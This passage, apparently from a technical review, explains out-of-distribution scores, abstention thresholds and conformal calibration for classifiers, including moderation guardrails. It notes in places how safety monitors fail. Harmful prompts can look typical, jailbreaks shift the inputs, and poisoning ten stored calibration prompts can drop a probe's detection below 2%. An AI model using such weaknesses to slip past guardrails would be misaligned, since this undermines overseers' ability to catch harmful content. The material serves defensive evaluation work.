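where p_k(x) is the softmax probability of class k. It measures how undecided the classifier is between the classes it knows. An input defeats it by having the features that separate those classes, whatever else it looks like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane, because the picture happens to contain a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They also found a real case. Their classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was as confident about images of striped textures as about familiar photographs.

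The energy score uses the logits z_k before the softmax:

s(x) = −log Σ e^(z_k).

The energy score is minus the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The largest logit dominates that sum, so the energy is roughly minus that logit and is high when no class matches well. The softmax discards the overall size of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Suppose one prompt has logits of 8 for "safe" and 8 for "unsafe", and another has 3 and −3. The maximum softmax probability is 0.5 for the first and 0.998 for the second, but the energies are −8.7 and −3.0, so the two scores rank the prompts in opposite orders. The energy score fails on an unfamiliar input that drives a few ReLU units very high, because the logits grow with those units and the energy falls.

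The Mahalanobis score compares the features φ(x) with the mean features μ_k of each class:

s(x) = min (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k),

where the minimum is over classes and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. It fails when an unfamiliar input has the same features as a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

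It can also fail at the class mean, where the score is zero but there may be no training data. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, represented 10,000 safe prompts as vectors of 1,024 numbers and found 90% of them in a thin shell around their mean. If the numbers vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the distances from the mean cluster around 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. An input at a distance of 5 would then be unlike any training prompt but score lower than all of them.

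The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example, x_(k):

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_(k))‖.

The k-nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of a class. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to isolated or mislabelled training examples, but more likely to flag rare kinds of familiar input as unfamiliar. With k = 50, a prompt in a language with only 20 training prompts can score as unfamiliar even if it nearly repeats one of them. The score also fails to detect dogs that share their features with cats.

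### The scores on one small dataset

Suppose a moderation model has two features and eight training prompts. The safe prompts are at (−1, 4), (1, 4), (−1, −4) and (1, −4), and the unsafe ones are at (9, 4), (11, 4), (9, −4) and (11, −4). Each class forms two clumps with a gap between them. The model's log-odds of "unsafe" are the first feature minus 5, so the decision boundary is halfway between the classes.

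The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature differs from its mean by 1 and the second by 4, so the variances are 1 and 16. The Mahalanobis score is then d₁² + d₂²/16, where d₁ and d₂ are the differences from the nearer class mean. Every training prompt scores 1 + 16/16 = 2 and is a distance of 2 from the nearest other training prompt.

| Input | Features | Confidence | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest training prompt |
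|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | as above | 0.982 or 0.998 | 2 | 2 |
| A: beside a clump | (3, 4) | 0.881 | 10 | 2 |
| B: between two clumps | (0, 0) | 0.993 | 0 | 4.1 |
| C: between the classes | (5, 4) | 0.500 | 26 | 4 |
| D: far away | (0, 40) | 0.993 | 100 | 36 |

If the operator sets each threshold to the strictest value that still accepts every training prompt, B and D pass on confidence, only B passes on the Mahalanobis score, and only A passes on nearest-neighbour distance. Only C fails all three. D has the same confidence as B because the second feature doesn't affect which label the model outputs. A range check on the two features would reject D and accept A, B and C.

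### Clipping activations on purpose

ReAct, a method from 2021, limits the activations of a trained network to make OOD inputs easier to detect. It works in three steps.

1. Record the last hidden layer's activations on training data and choose a limit c, such as their 90th percentile.
2. For each new input, replace every activation h_j with min(h_j, c).
3. Compute the logits from the clipped activations, and the energy from the logits.

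ReAct clips activations at a limit because unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large ones. With four units, output weights of 1 and a limit of 2, a familiar input with activations 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6 has a logit of 7.1 before clipping and 6.9 after. An unfamiliar input with activations 0.1, 0.2, 9 and 0.3 has a higher logit before clipping, 9.6, but only 2.6 after. If an unfamiliar input's activations all stay below 2, clipping doesn't change its logit, so ReAct cannot help detect it.

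ReAct clips activations above a limit set from the training data, which familiar inputs seldom exceed. A tanh unit's output already has a fixed limit, so ReAct has almost nothing to clip in a saturated tanh layer.

ReAct's results vary by dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 15 sets of OOD images, and ReAct accepted the fewest OOD images on one of those sets. Ganguly and colleagues adapted ReAct to text and measured AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 on six collections of toxic text, mostly below the 0.5 expected by chance. This was a hard test for ReAct because the text vectors came without a classifier, so Ganguly and colleagues had to train a substitute to supply the logits.

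### Ambiguous inputs and outliers

An operator usually wants to abstain on both ambiguous familiar inputs and outliers. Chow's rule can cover both cases. Let m(x) be the probability that the top label is right if input x is familiar, and let r(x) be the odds that x is an outlier. Suppose any label on an outlier counts as an error.

1. The input is familiar with probability 1/(1 + r(x)).
2. The label is therefore right with probability m(x)/(1 + r(x)).
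3. Chow's rule abstains when this is below 1 − c, which means when m(x) < (1 − c)(1 + r(x)).

With c = 0.1 and no outliers, the threshold on m(x) is the usual 0.9. If the odds of an outlier are 1 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.945. If the odds are higher than 1 to 9, the threshold exceeds 1, and the classifier should abstain however confident it is.

The maximum softmax probability estimates m(x). If the estimate is accurate, it is the best possible score for rejecting ambiguous familiar inputs, and it is still the best when outliers are equally likely everywhere. When r(x) varies, it can be a poor score. B and D in the table have the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can accept one and reject the other, even if all the outliers resemble D. A pure outlier score does not use m(x), so it accepts a familiar prompt even when that prompt is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

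The ratio r(x) equals π p_out(x) / ((1 − π) p_in(x)), where π is the share of outliers in the traffic, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar inputs and outliers. Estimating it is the difficult part, because the training data give an estimate of p_in but contain no information about p_out. Methods that flag low-density inputs in effect assume that p_out is the same everywhere, so that r(x) varies only with p_in(x).

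Li and colleagues showed that a low confidence score can mean either an ambiguous input or an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are less confident about these even though they come from the training distribution. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An operator who only wants to avoid errors may be content to abstain on both, but the distinction matters more when the fallback depends on the reason for abstaining. A reviewer can settle an ambiguous prompt under the existing policy, but a new kind of prompt may need a new policy or new training data.

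### Scoring the probability of an error

Heng and Soh avoid estimating the density of outliers by separating inputs that the classifier labels correctly from those it mislabels, whether familiar or shifted. Let p_c(x) and p_w(x) be the densities of these two groups. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that a threshold on the ratio of two densities gives the fewest false acceptances for any given rate of false rejections. The best score for abstention is therefore p_c(x)/p_w(x), or any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

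By Bayes' theorem, this ratio equals the odds that the label is right, times a factor that is the same for every input. Ranking by the ratio is thus the same as ranking by the probability of a correct label, which is m(x)/(1 + r(x)) in the rule above. If the softmax probabilities were calibrated on the inputs the classifier actually receives, the maximum softmax probability would be optimal. They seldom are, so Heng and Soh tested scores that depend less on calibration:

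- **Logit gap.** This is the difference between the two highest logits. Dividing all logits by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged.
- **Δ-MDS.** It computes one Mahalanobis distance to the training examples that the classifier labelled correctly and another to those it mislabelled, then takes the difference.
- **Δ-KNN.** It does the same with the average log-distance to the k nearest examples of each kind. Values of k from 25 to 50 worked well.
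- **Combinations.** These add a distance score to a logit score, after scaling them to a similar size.

The tests mixed ordinary inputs with shifted ones, such as sketches and corrupted photographs of the same classes. The table gives the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, rescaled so that 0 means every right label ranks above every wrong one and 1 matches a random ranking. CLIP matches images to text, EVA is a conventional image classifier, and DistilBERT classified Amazon reviews.

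| Score | CLIP, average of seven image tests | EVA, average of four image tests | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.573 | 0.428 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Logit gap | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Best combination | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.387 |

The two classic distance scores did worse than plain confidence in all three columns, and energy on CLIP did worse than random. These results agree with Guérin and colleagues' finding that detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting errors.

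Most of the improvement on images came from the logit gap, which cannot help a model with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". With two classes, the maximum softmax probability is the sigmoid of the logit gap, so both rank inputs in the same order. The improvement on text was small, from 0.401 to 0.387.

Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN also need training examples that the classifier mislabels, which can be scarce, as they were for Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. With CLIP on ImageNet, Heng and Soh's combination of Δ-KNN and the logit gap scored 0.187 with all the labelled images but 0.245 with about one per class, no better than the logit gap alone at 0.246. Both methods estimate p_w from errors on familiar data, but a new kind of shift may cause errors elsewhere in the feature space.

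### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement to these scores can make them reliable OOD detectors. Their argument has four premises.

1. **A classifier learns only what separates its training classes.** It has no reason to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, which a real detector could not do because it would need the OOD images in advance. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect.
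2. **Where the features do differ, the detector cannot know which differences matter.** When the researchers kept only the feature directions that best exposed a given OOD dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen to expose ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.
3. **Doubt about the label is different from doubt about the input's origin.** Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, and unfamiliar ones can match one class strongly. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.
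4. **The usual repairs do not change the question.** Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for outliers similar to those in training. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an extra class made of cups and skyscrapers detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Bayesian methods became worse detectors as training data increased, because the uncertainty they measure shrinks with more data.

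Modelling the density of familiar inputs does not solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 flags only high values, which happens to be the ideal test for these outliers and gives an AUROC of 0.921. The perfect model detects these outliers less well because it contains no information about where they are.

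The best reply is that a score can be useful without directly measuring whether an input is out of distribution, provided it ranks most of the inputs that matter in roughly the right order. Pearce and colleagues found that plain confidence often does this for images. Even Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

Their question is also not quite the right one for abstention. They trained BART, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they count it as a failure that BART treated more than 95% of another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its examples is harmful only if BART gets them wrong. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that models cope with mild covariate shift instead of flagging it.

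No score computed from a model's features can flag a new kind of harmful request that has the same features as harmless ones, and this remains a serious problem for safety classifiers.

### Near and far OOD inputs

How well the scores rank inputs depends largely on how similar the OOD inputs are to the training data. Researchers call an input near-OOD if it belongs to a new class resembling the known ones, and far-OOD if it is plainly different. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, assigns whole datasets to each group. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet as SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far sets as iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

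The table shows the percentage of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The figures for maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis score come from *RankOOD* (2025). The last column comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used EVA02-L, a much stronger network, and picked the best of 21 detectors for each dataset.

| OpenOOD dataset | Group | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | EVA02-L, best detector |
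|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | far | 26% | 59% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 35% | 68% | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | 45% | 58% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | near | 44% | 75% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | near | 66% | 84% | 33.1% |

The stronger network does far better on both groups. The results in the last column are optimistic, because an operator cannot choose the best detector for outliers that have not yet appeared. The near and far labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since EVA02-L accepted more of the far set Textures than of the near set NINCO.

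A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many outliers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a CLIP-based detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO and 0.97 on Textures. At the 95% threshold, the detector accepted 61% of the NINCO images and 18% of the Textures images.

Some published results are inflated because the detector was fitted on examples from the OOD dataset used to test it. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured the effect by fitting detectors with and without the target dataset. On ImageNet, a linear detector on the network's features reached an average AUROC of 0.989 when fitted on other images from the same OOD dataset, and 0.917 when fitted only on different OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A score that used no OOD data reached 0.808 there, so fitting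 had made detection of new datasets worse. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set caused no inflation.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L with its best detector accepted 65% of them. The researchers then gave SigLIP2-g, a model that compares images with text, names of things outside the 1,000 classes. It accepted 51% of the images when a language model had generated the names as close relatives of each class, and 6% when it had the correct names of the OOD objects. The model's features were therefore good enough to separate most of these images, but the detector needed the names of the OOD objects to do so, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' second premise.

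### Modelling typical safe text

Most moderation models learn from examples of harm. Ganguly and colleagues designed T3 ("Trust The Typical") to learn from safe text alone and flag whatever departs from it. Its reference set contained about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for chatbots.

1. Three sentence encoders each convert the prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest reference neighbour. "Precision" records whether the new prompt lies in any of these balls, and "density" measures how many contain it.
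3. T3 draws another ball around the new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" records whether it contains any.
4. A statistical model fitted to these measurements on safe prompts turns the resulting 12 numbers into an OOD score.

The next table shows the false alarm rate, the percentage of safe texts that a system flags when its threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. The image benchmarks fix the share of familiar inputs instead. T3 has two versions, and the table reports the one that uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe data.

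| Harmful texts | T3 AUROC | T3 false alarms | Fewest false alarms among other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard) |
| BeaverTails (harmful prompts) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
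| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

With only English safe prompts as its reference, T3 also reached an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark. Checking a response every 20 tokens during generation added at most 6% to the running time.

The best results are hard to interpret because, in most tests, the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. In the OffensEval test, the safe texts were instructions to a chatbot and the harmful ones were social media posts. A detector can separate the two by style without recognising harm, and the test includes no harmless posts to check for this. A plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944 in a similar comparison between safe and toxic texts.

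OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe prompts come from the same benchmark as the harmful ones and are designed to resemble them. T3's false-alarm rate there was 25%. Ganguly and colleagues also tested the systems on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people preferred one response in each pair. T3 and every other system performed at about chance. The researchers attribute this to the data, since even the preferred responses contain profanity and paired responses are often nearly identical. They point to better results on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, where T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and a 4.4% false-alarm rate. They conclude that typicality works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions, and they suggest adding a reasoning model for cases near the boundary.

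T3's score for a prompt also depends on the other prompts in the same batch, because recall and coverage use a ball around the prompt whose size depends on those other prompts. If a batch contains many similar attacks, each has close neighbours and therefore a small ball, which probably contains no safe reference prompts. A single attack among thousands of ordinary prompts may have a much larger ball that does contain some, which would make it look more typical. In a separate comparison on four datasets, removing recall and coverage raised false alarms from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. An operator would need to test T3 on batches with a realistic share of attacks.

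### An output layer that measures familiarity

Another approach is to build familiarity into the classifier's confidence. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the softmax with

sdm(z)_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·z_k).

The formula combines three quantities:

- **Similarity, q.** Starting from the nearest training example and moving outward, q counts how many in a row the model classified correctly with the same label that it now predicts. It stops at the first exception.
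- **Distance, d.** This runs from 1, for an input that coincides with a training example, to 0, for one farther from its nearest training example than any input in a held-out calibration set.
- **Magnitude, z.** These are the logits, as in an ordinary softmax.

With q = e − 2 and d = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary softmax. For two classes with logits 3 apart, the softmax gives a confidence of 0.953. If q = 98 and d = 0.5, the base is 100 and the confidence for the same logits is 0.999. If q = 0 and d = 0.5, the base is 2 and the confidence is 0.739. If d = 0, the confidence is 0.5 however large the logits are, so a distant input always leads to abstention.

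Schmaltz added this layer to language models with frozen weights and trained it on about 18,000 movie reviews to classify sentiment. The selection rule aimed for at least 95% accuracy within each class and required a minimum similarity, which Schmaltz set using calibration data. With Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the system answered 68% of new movie reviews, with 99% accuracy. On social media posts, which differ from the reviews in topic, style and length, it answered about 1%, all correctly. The original Phi-3.5 with a confidence threshold of 0.95 answered 96% of the posts, but only 78% of those answers were correct.

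Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining. The original model answered about 75% of all posts correctly and 21% wrongly. The new layer abstained on nearly everything, so it lost between three and four correct answers for every error it avoided. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention, the new layer reduces the average loss from about 0.21 to 0.10. If the penalty for abstaining is more than about 0.22, answering gives the lower average loss.

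In a test of judging whether statements were true or false, the Phi-3.5 system answered 12% of the statements and was always right, but it only ever gave the label "true". A moderation model that behaved this way would send every case of one class to the fallback. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, the calibration procedure found no region that met the 95% target, so the system abstained on every statement. The layer also has to store a vector for every training example and search them for each new input, a computational load that Schmaltz compares to that of ordinary document retrieval.

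## Turning a score into a decision to abstain

The operator chooses a threshold T, and the system abstains on every input whose OOD score is T or higher. Chow's rule derives its threshold from the penalty assigned to abstaining, but it needs an accurate probability of error. OOD scores such as distances and energies are not probabilities, so operators set T from data.

### Setting a threshold on held-out scores

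The usual method takes a quantile of scores on familiar inputs.

1. Collect familiar inputs that played no part in training.
2. Compute the OOD score of each.
3. Choose the share of familiar inputs that the system may reject, such as 1%.
4. Set T so that this share of the scores is at or above it. With 1,000 scores, T is the tenth-highest.

The inputs must be new because a model's training examples look too familiar. With the nearest-neighbour score, for example, every stored training example is at distance zero from itself.

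Only ten of the 1,000 held-out inputs reach the threshold, so its position depends partly on chance. Even if traffic exactly matches the held-out data, the true rejection rate can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 held-out inputs, the range narrows to 0.7–1.3%.

This procedure limits how often the system abstains on familiar inputs, but it does not limit errors. To limit selective risk, an operator also needs labels. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes the standard approach, which is to compute the score and the loss on each labelled calibration example and then pick the threshold that meets the target. For example, the operator can rank the examples from most to least familiar and accept as many as possible without the error rate among them exceeding 5%.

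That error rate is itself an estimate. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, therefore compare the target with an upper confidence bound,

R̂ + z √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n),

where R̂ is the error rate among the n accepted examples and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a single threshold. If 10 of 200 accepted examples are wrong, the estimate is 5% but the bound is 7.5%. The formula breaks down when there are no errors. With 20 accepted examples and none wrong, it gives a bound of zero, while an exact binomial calculation gives 14%.

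All of these thresholds depend on the calibration data resembling the traffic. Liang and colleagues leave open how to build a calibration set for traffic that will shift.

### Most abstentions are on normal inputs

OOD inputs are usually rare, which limits what an operator can infer from an abstention. Suppose a moderation model receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are OOD. If its detector rejects 5% of the normal prompts and 80% of the OOD ones, the model abstains on 49,950 normal prompts and 800 OOD ones. Only about 1.6% of the rejected prompts are OOD, so a reviewer has to read about 63 of them, on average, to find one OOD prompt.

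The same detector looks excellent on a benchmark where half the inputs are OOD, because 94% of its abstentions are on OOD inputs. In real traffic, catching more OOD prompts would barely raise the OOD share of abstentions, which would be only 2% even if the detector caught all 1,000.

The rejection rate on normal prompts would have to fall to 0.08% for half the abstentions to be on OOD prompts, with 80% of OOD prompts still caught. At that rate, an operator would need 12,500 held-out normal prompts for ten to reach the threshold, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more of the OOD prompts.

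Some of the 49,950 abstentions on normal prompts are still useful, because the model would have mislabelled those prompts. The number of useful abstentions depends on how well the score predicts errors.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A shift can make a detector's threshold unsuitable without changing how the detector ranks inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that 1% of familiar inputs exceed it. Now suppose that every score, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, rises by one standard deviation. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, but 9.2% of familiar inputs now exceed the old threshold.

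*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect in moderation. Its probes are linear classifiers that read a language model's hidden states and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim trained each probe on a public model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with an updated release without changing the probe or threshold, so the same prompts produced different hidden states. These probes flag prompts instead of abstaining, but a threshold on an OOD score computed from hidden states is vulnerable to the same problem.

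When an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the share of benign prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe instead flagged fewer harmful prompts. Its detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those ten were among the first nine tests, where most of the updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The other nine tests mostly compared instruction-tuned models with their successors. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain why large increases were more common in the first nine tests.

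Monitoring AUROC is a poor way to detect changes in the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim tested the first group's probes at many layers, a rule based on falls in AUROC caught 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A better check runs a stored set of benign prompts through the new model and uses the mean and spread of their scores to estimate how many will exceed the threshold. It caught 92% of those cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

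The stored prompts can also be used to correct the threshold without new labels. In all nine tests of the first group, resetting the threshold on the prompts' new scores brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The reset does not restore detection lost in the update. After the first Mistral update and the reset, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

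The repair also depends on who can write to the stored set. Replacing ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones cut detection to below 2% in all nine tests. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, so ten such prompts are enough to raise it above every benign prompt's score.

### Useful rankings with unreliable probabilities

A change in the inputs can have the same effect on a confidence score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct. They wanted a method for services that can't label any of their traffic because privacy rules forbid anyone to read the prompts. They used 13 public datasets of harmful prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary requests, holding out each in turn as the unfamiliar traffic and training the models on the other twelve.

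The best-calibrated model, a fine-tuned Phi-4 that assessed the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, had an expected calibration error of 0.206. This measure groups decisions by their estimated probability of being correct and averages the gap between that probability and the share that are correct. With an average gap of about 21 percentage points, an operator can't set the threshold at 0.9 and expect at most 10% errors. Yet the model's AUROC was 0.781, so it usually ranked correct decisions above wrong ones.

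Abstaining based on this ranking reduced errors considerably. The three guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of test examples. For each guardrail, the best correctness model could keep 24% to 36% of the decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. Faulkner and colleagues found these operating points using the labels of the held-out datasets, which an operator wouldn't have for new traffic. They advise operators to set thresholds from the error rates measured at each level of coverage, rather than take the probabilities at face value. Measuring those rates still requires some labelled data that resembles the traffic.

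### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies this method to moderation in four steps.

1. **Score.** For each of n labelled calibration prompts, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. A high score means that the true label looked unlikely.
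2. **Quantile.** Choose a tolerated miss rate ε. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th-smallest score.
3. **Label set.** For a new prompt, form the set of all labels whose probability is at least 1 − q.
4. **Decision.** If the set holds exactly one label, output it. If the set is empty or holds both labels, abstain.

Suppose q is 0.6, so a label enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.4. If the classifier gives a prompt a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, the set is {unsafe} and the classifier outputs that label. If the probability is 0.5, both labels enter the set and the classifier abstains. If q is 0.35 instead, a label enters only if its probability is at least 0.65, so the prompt at 0.5 gets an empty set and the classifier again abstains. For both values of q, the classifier abstains on a middle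 band of probabilities, as it does under Chow's rule with two labels.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. With 99 calibration scores, the new prompt's score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 0.9 probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

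However, the guarantee applies to the sets, and an operator usually cares about the labels that the classifier outputs. Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is a clearer name because a selective classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Suppose the inclusion rate is 90% and the classifier abstains on half of all prompts because their sets hold both labels. Those sets always contain the true label, so the 10% of sets that miss it are all in the other half. If each of these holds a single wrong label, the selective risk is 20%.

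A different problem is that a very accurate classifier can abstain needlessly. If it mislabels only 2% of prompts and ε is 0.1, about 10% of the sets will still miss the true label. At most 2% can contain only the wrong label, so at least 8% are empty, and the system abstains on those prompts. An operator can avoid this by choosing a smaller ε.

Conformal calibration also does not improve a weak score. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on simulated robot arms, using a small network to predict whether an action would use unsafe force. Without abstention, 8.6% of actions were unsafe. With abstention, the rate among executed actions was 3.4% using an ordinary threshold from held-out data and 3.1% using a conformal one, at nearly the same coverage. The choice of score mattered more. The absolute correlation with unsafe outcomes was 0.38 for the trained predictor's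 scores and 0.05 for the robot policy's own confidence.

### Reweighting after a shift

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the new prompts no longer come from the same source as the calibration prompts. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction for covariate shift that counts each calibration score in proportion to a density ratio, which is how common that kind of input is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

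For example, suppose a calibration set contains 90 English prompts with scores below 0.3 and 10 Malay prompts with scores from 0.40 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05. With ε = 0.1, q is the 91st-smallest score, 0.40. Then the share of Malay prompts in the traffic rises to half. Each English score now has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each Malay score a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ten Malay scores make up half the total weight, and q rises to 0.80. The classifier used to abstain when the probability of "unsafe" was between 0.4 and 0.6. It now abstains between 0.2 and 0.8, because half the traffic is in a language it handles less well.

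This works only if the calibration set contains some inputs like the new ones. If it had contained no Malay prompts, the operator would have had nothing to give more weight to. The operator also has to estimate the ratios, usually by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and puts the odds that an input is new at 3 to 1, the estimated ratio for that input is 3.

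Leong tried the method on four moderation classifiers, using logistic regression on their embeddings to tell old prompts from new. A separate monitor on the stream of scores was meant to trigger the reweighting. The table shows how many percentage points of inclusion rate each classifier lost after a shift and how many reweighting restored.

| Classifier | Paraphrases: lost | Paraphrases: restored | Jailbreaks: lost | Jailbreaks: restored |
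|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 | 39.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The repair did almost nothing for three of the four. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the calibration set had only 300 prompts. With so many dimensions, the logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every estimated ratio was close to zero, as if no calibration prompt resembled the new traffic. Leong's code raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1, so all 300 prompts got the same weight, which is nearly the same as no reweighting. Even the small gains in the table come at least partly from the formula, which gives the new prompt a weight of 1 and so raises the quantile from 90.3% to 93.0%.

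The failure is easy to miss because the code runs normally and the standard diagnostic, effective sample size, shows no problem. Effective sample size drops when a few examples carry most of the weight, and it reaches its maximum of 300 when all the weights are equal.

A control experiment showed that the separation can be spurious. Leong split benign prompts at random into two groups, so there was no shift between them. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it was trained on, but its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53, about chance. Leong did not run this control for Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

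Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, made perfect separation impossible. On the jailbreak prompts, the inclusion rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128. Leong measured the improvement in inclusion rate only on the jailbreak prompts.

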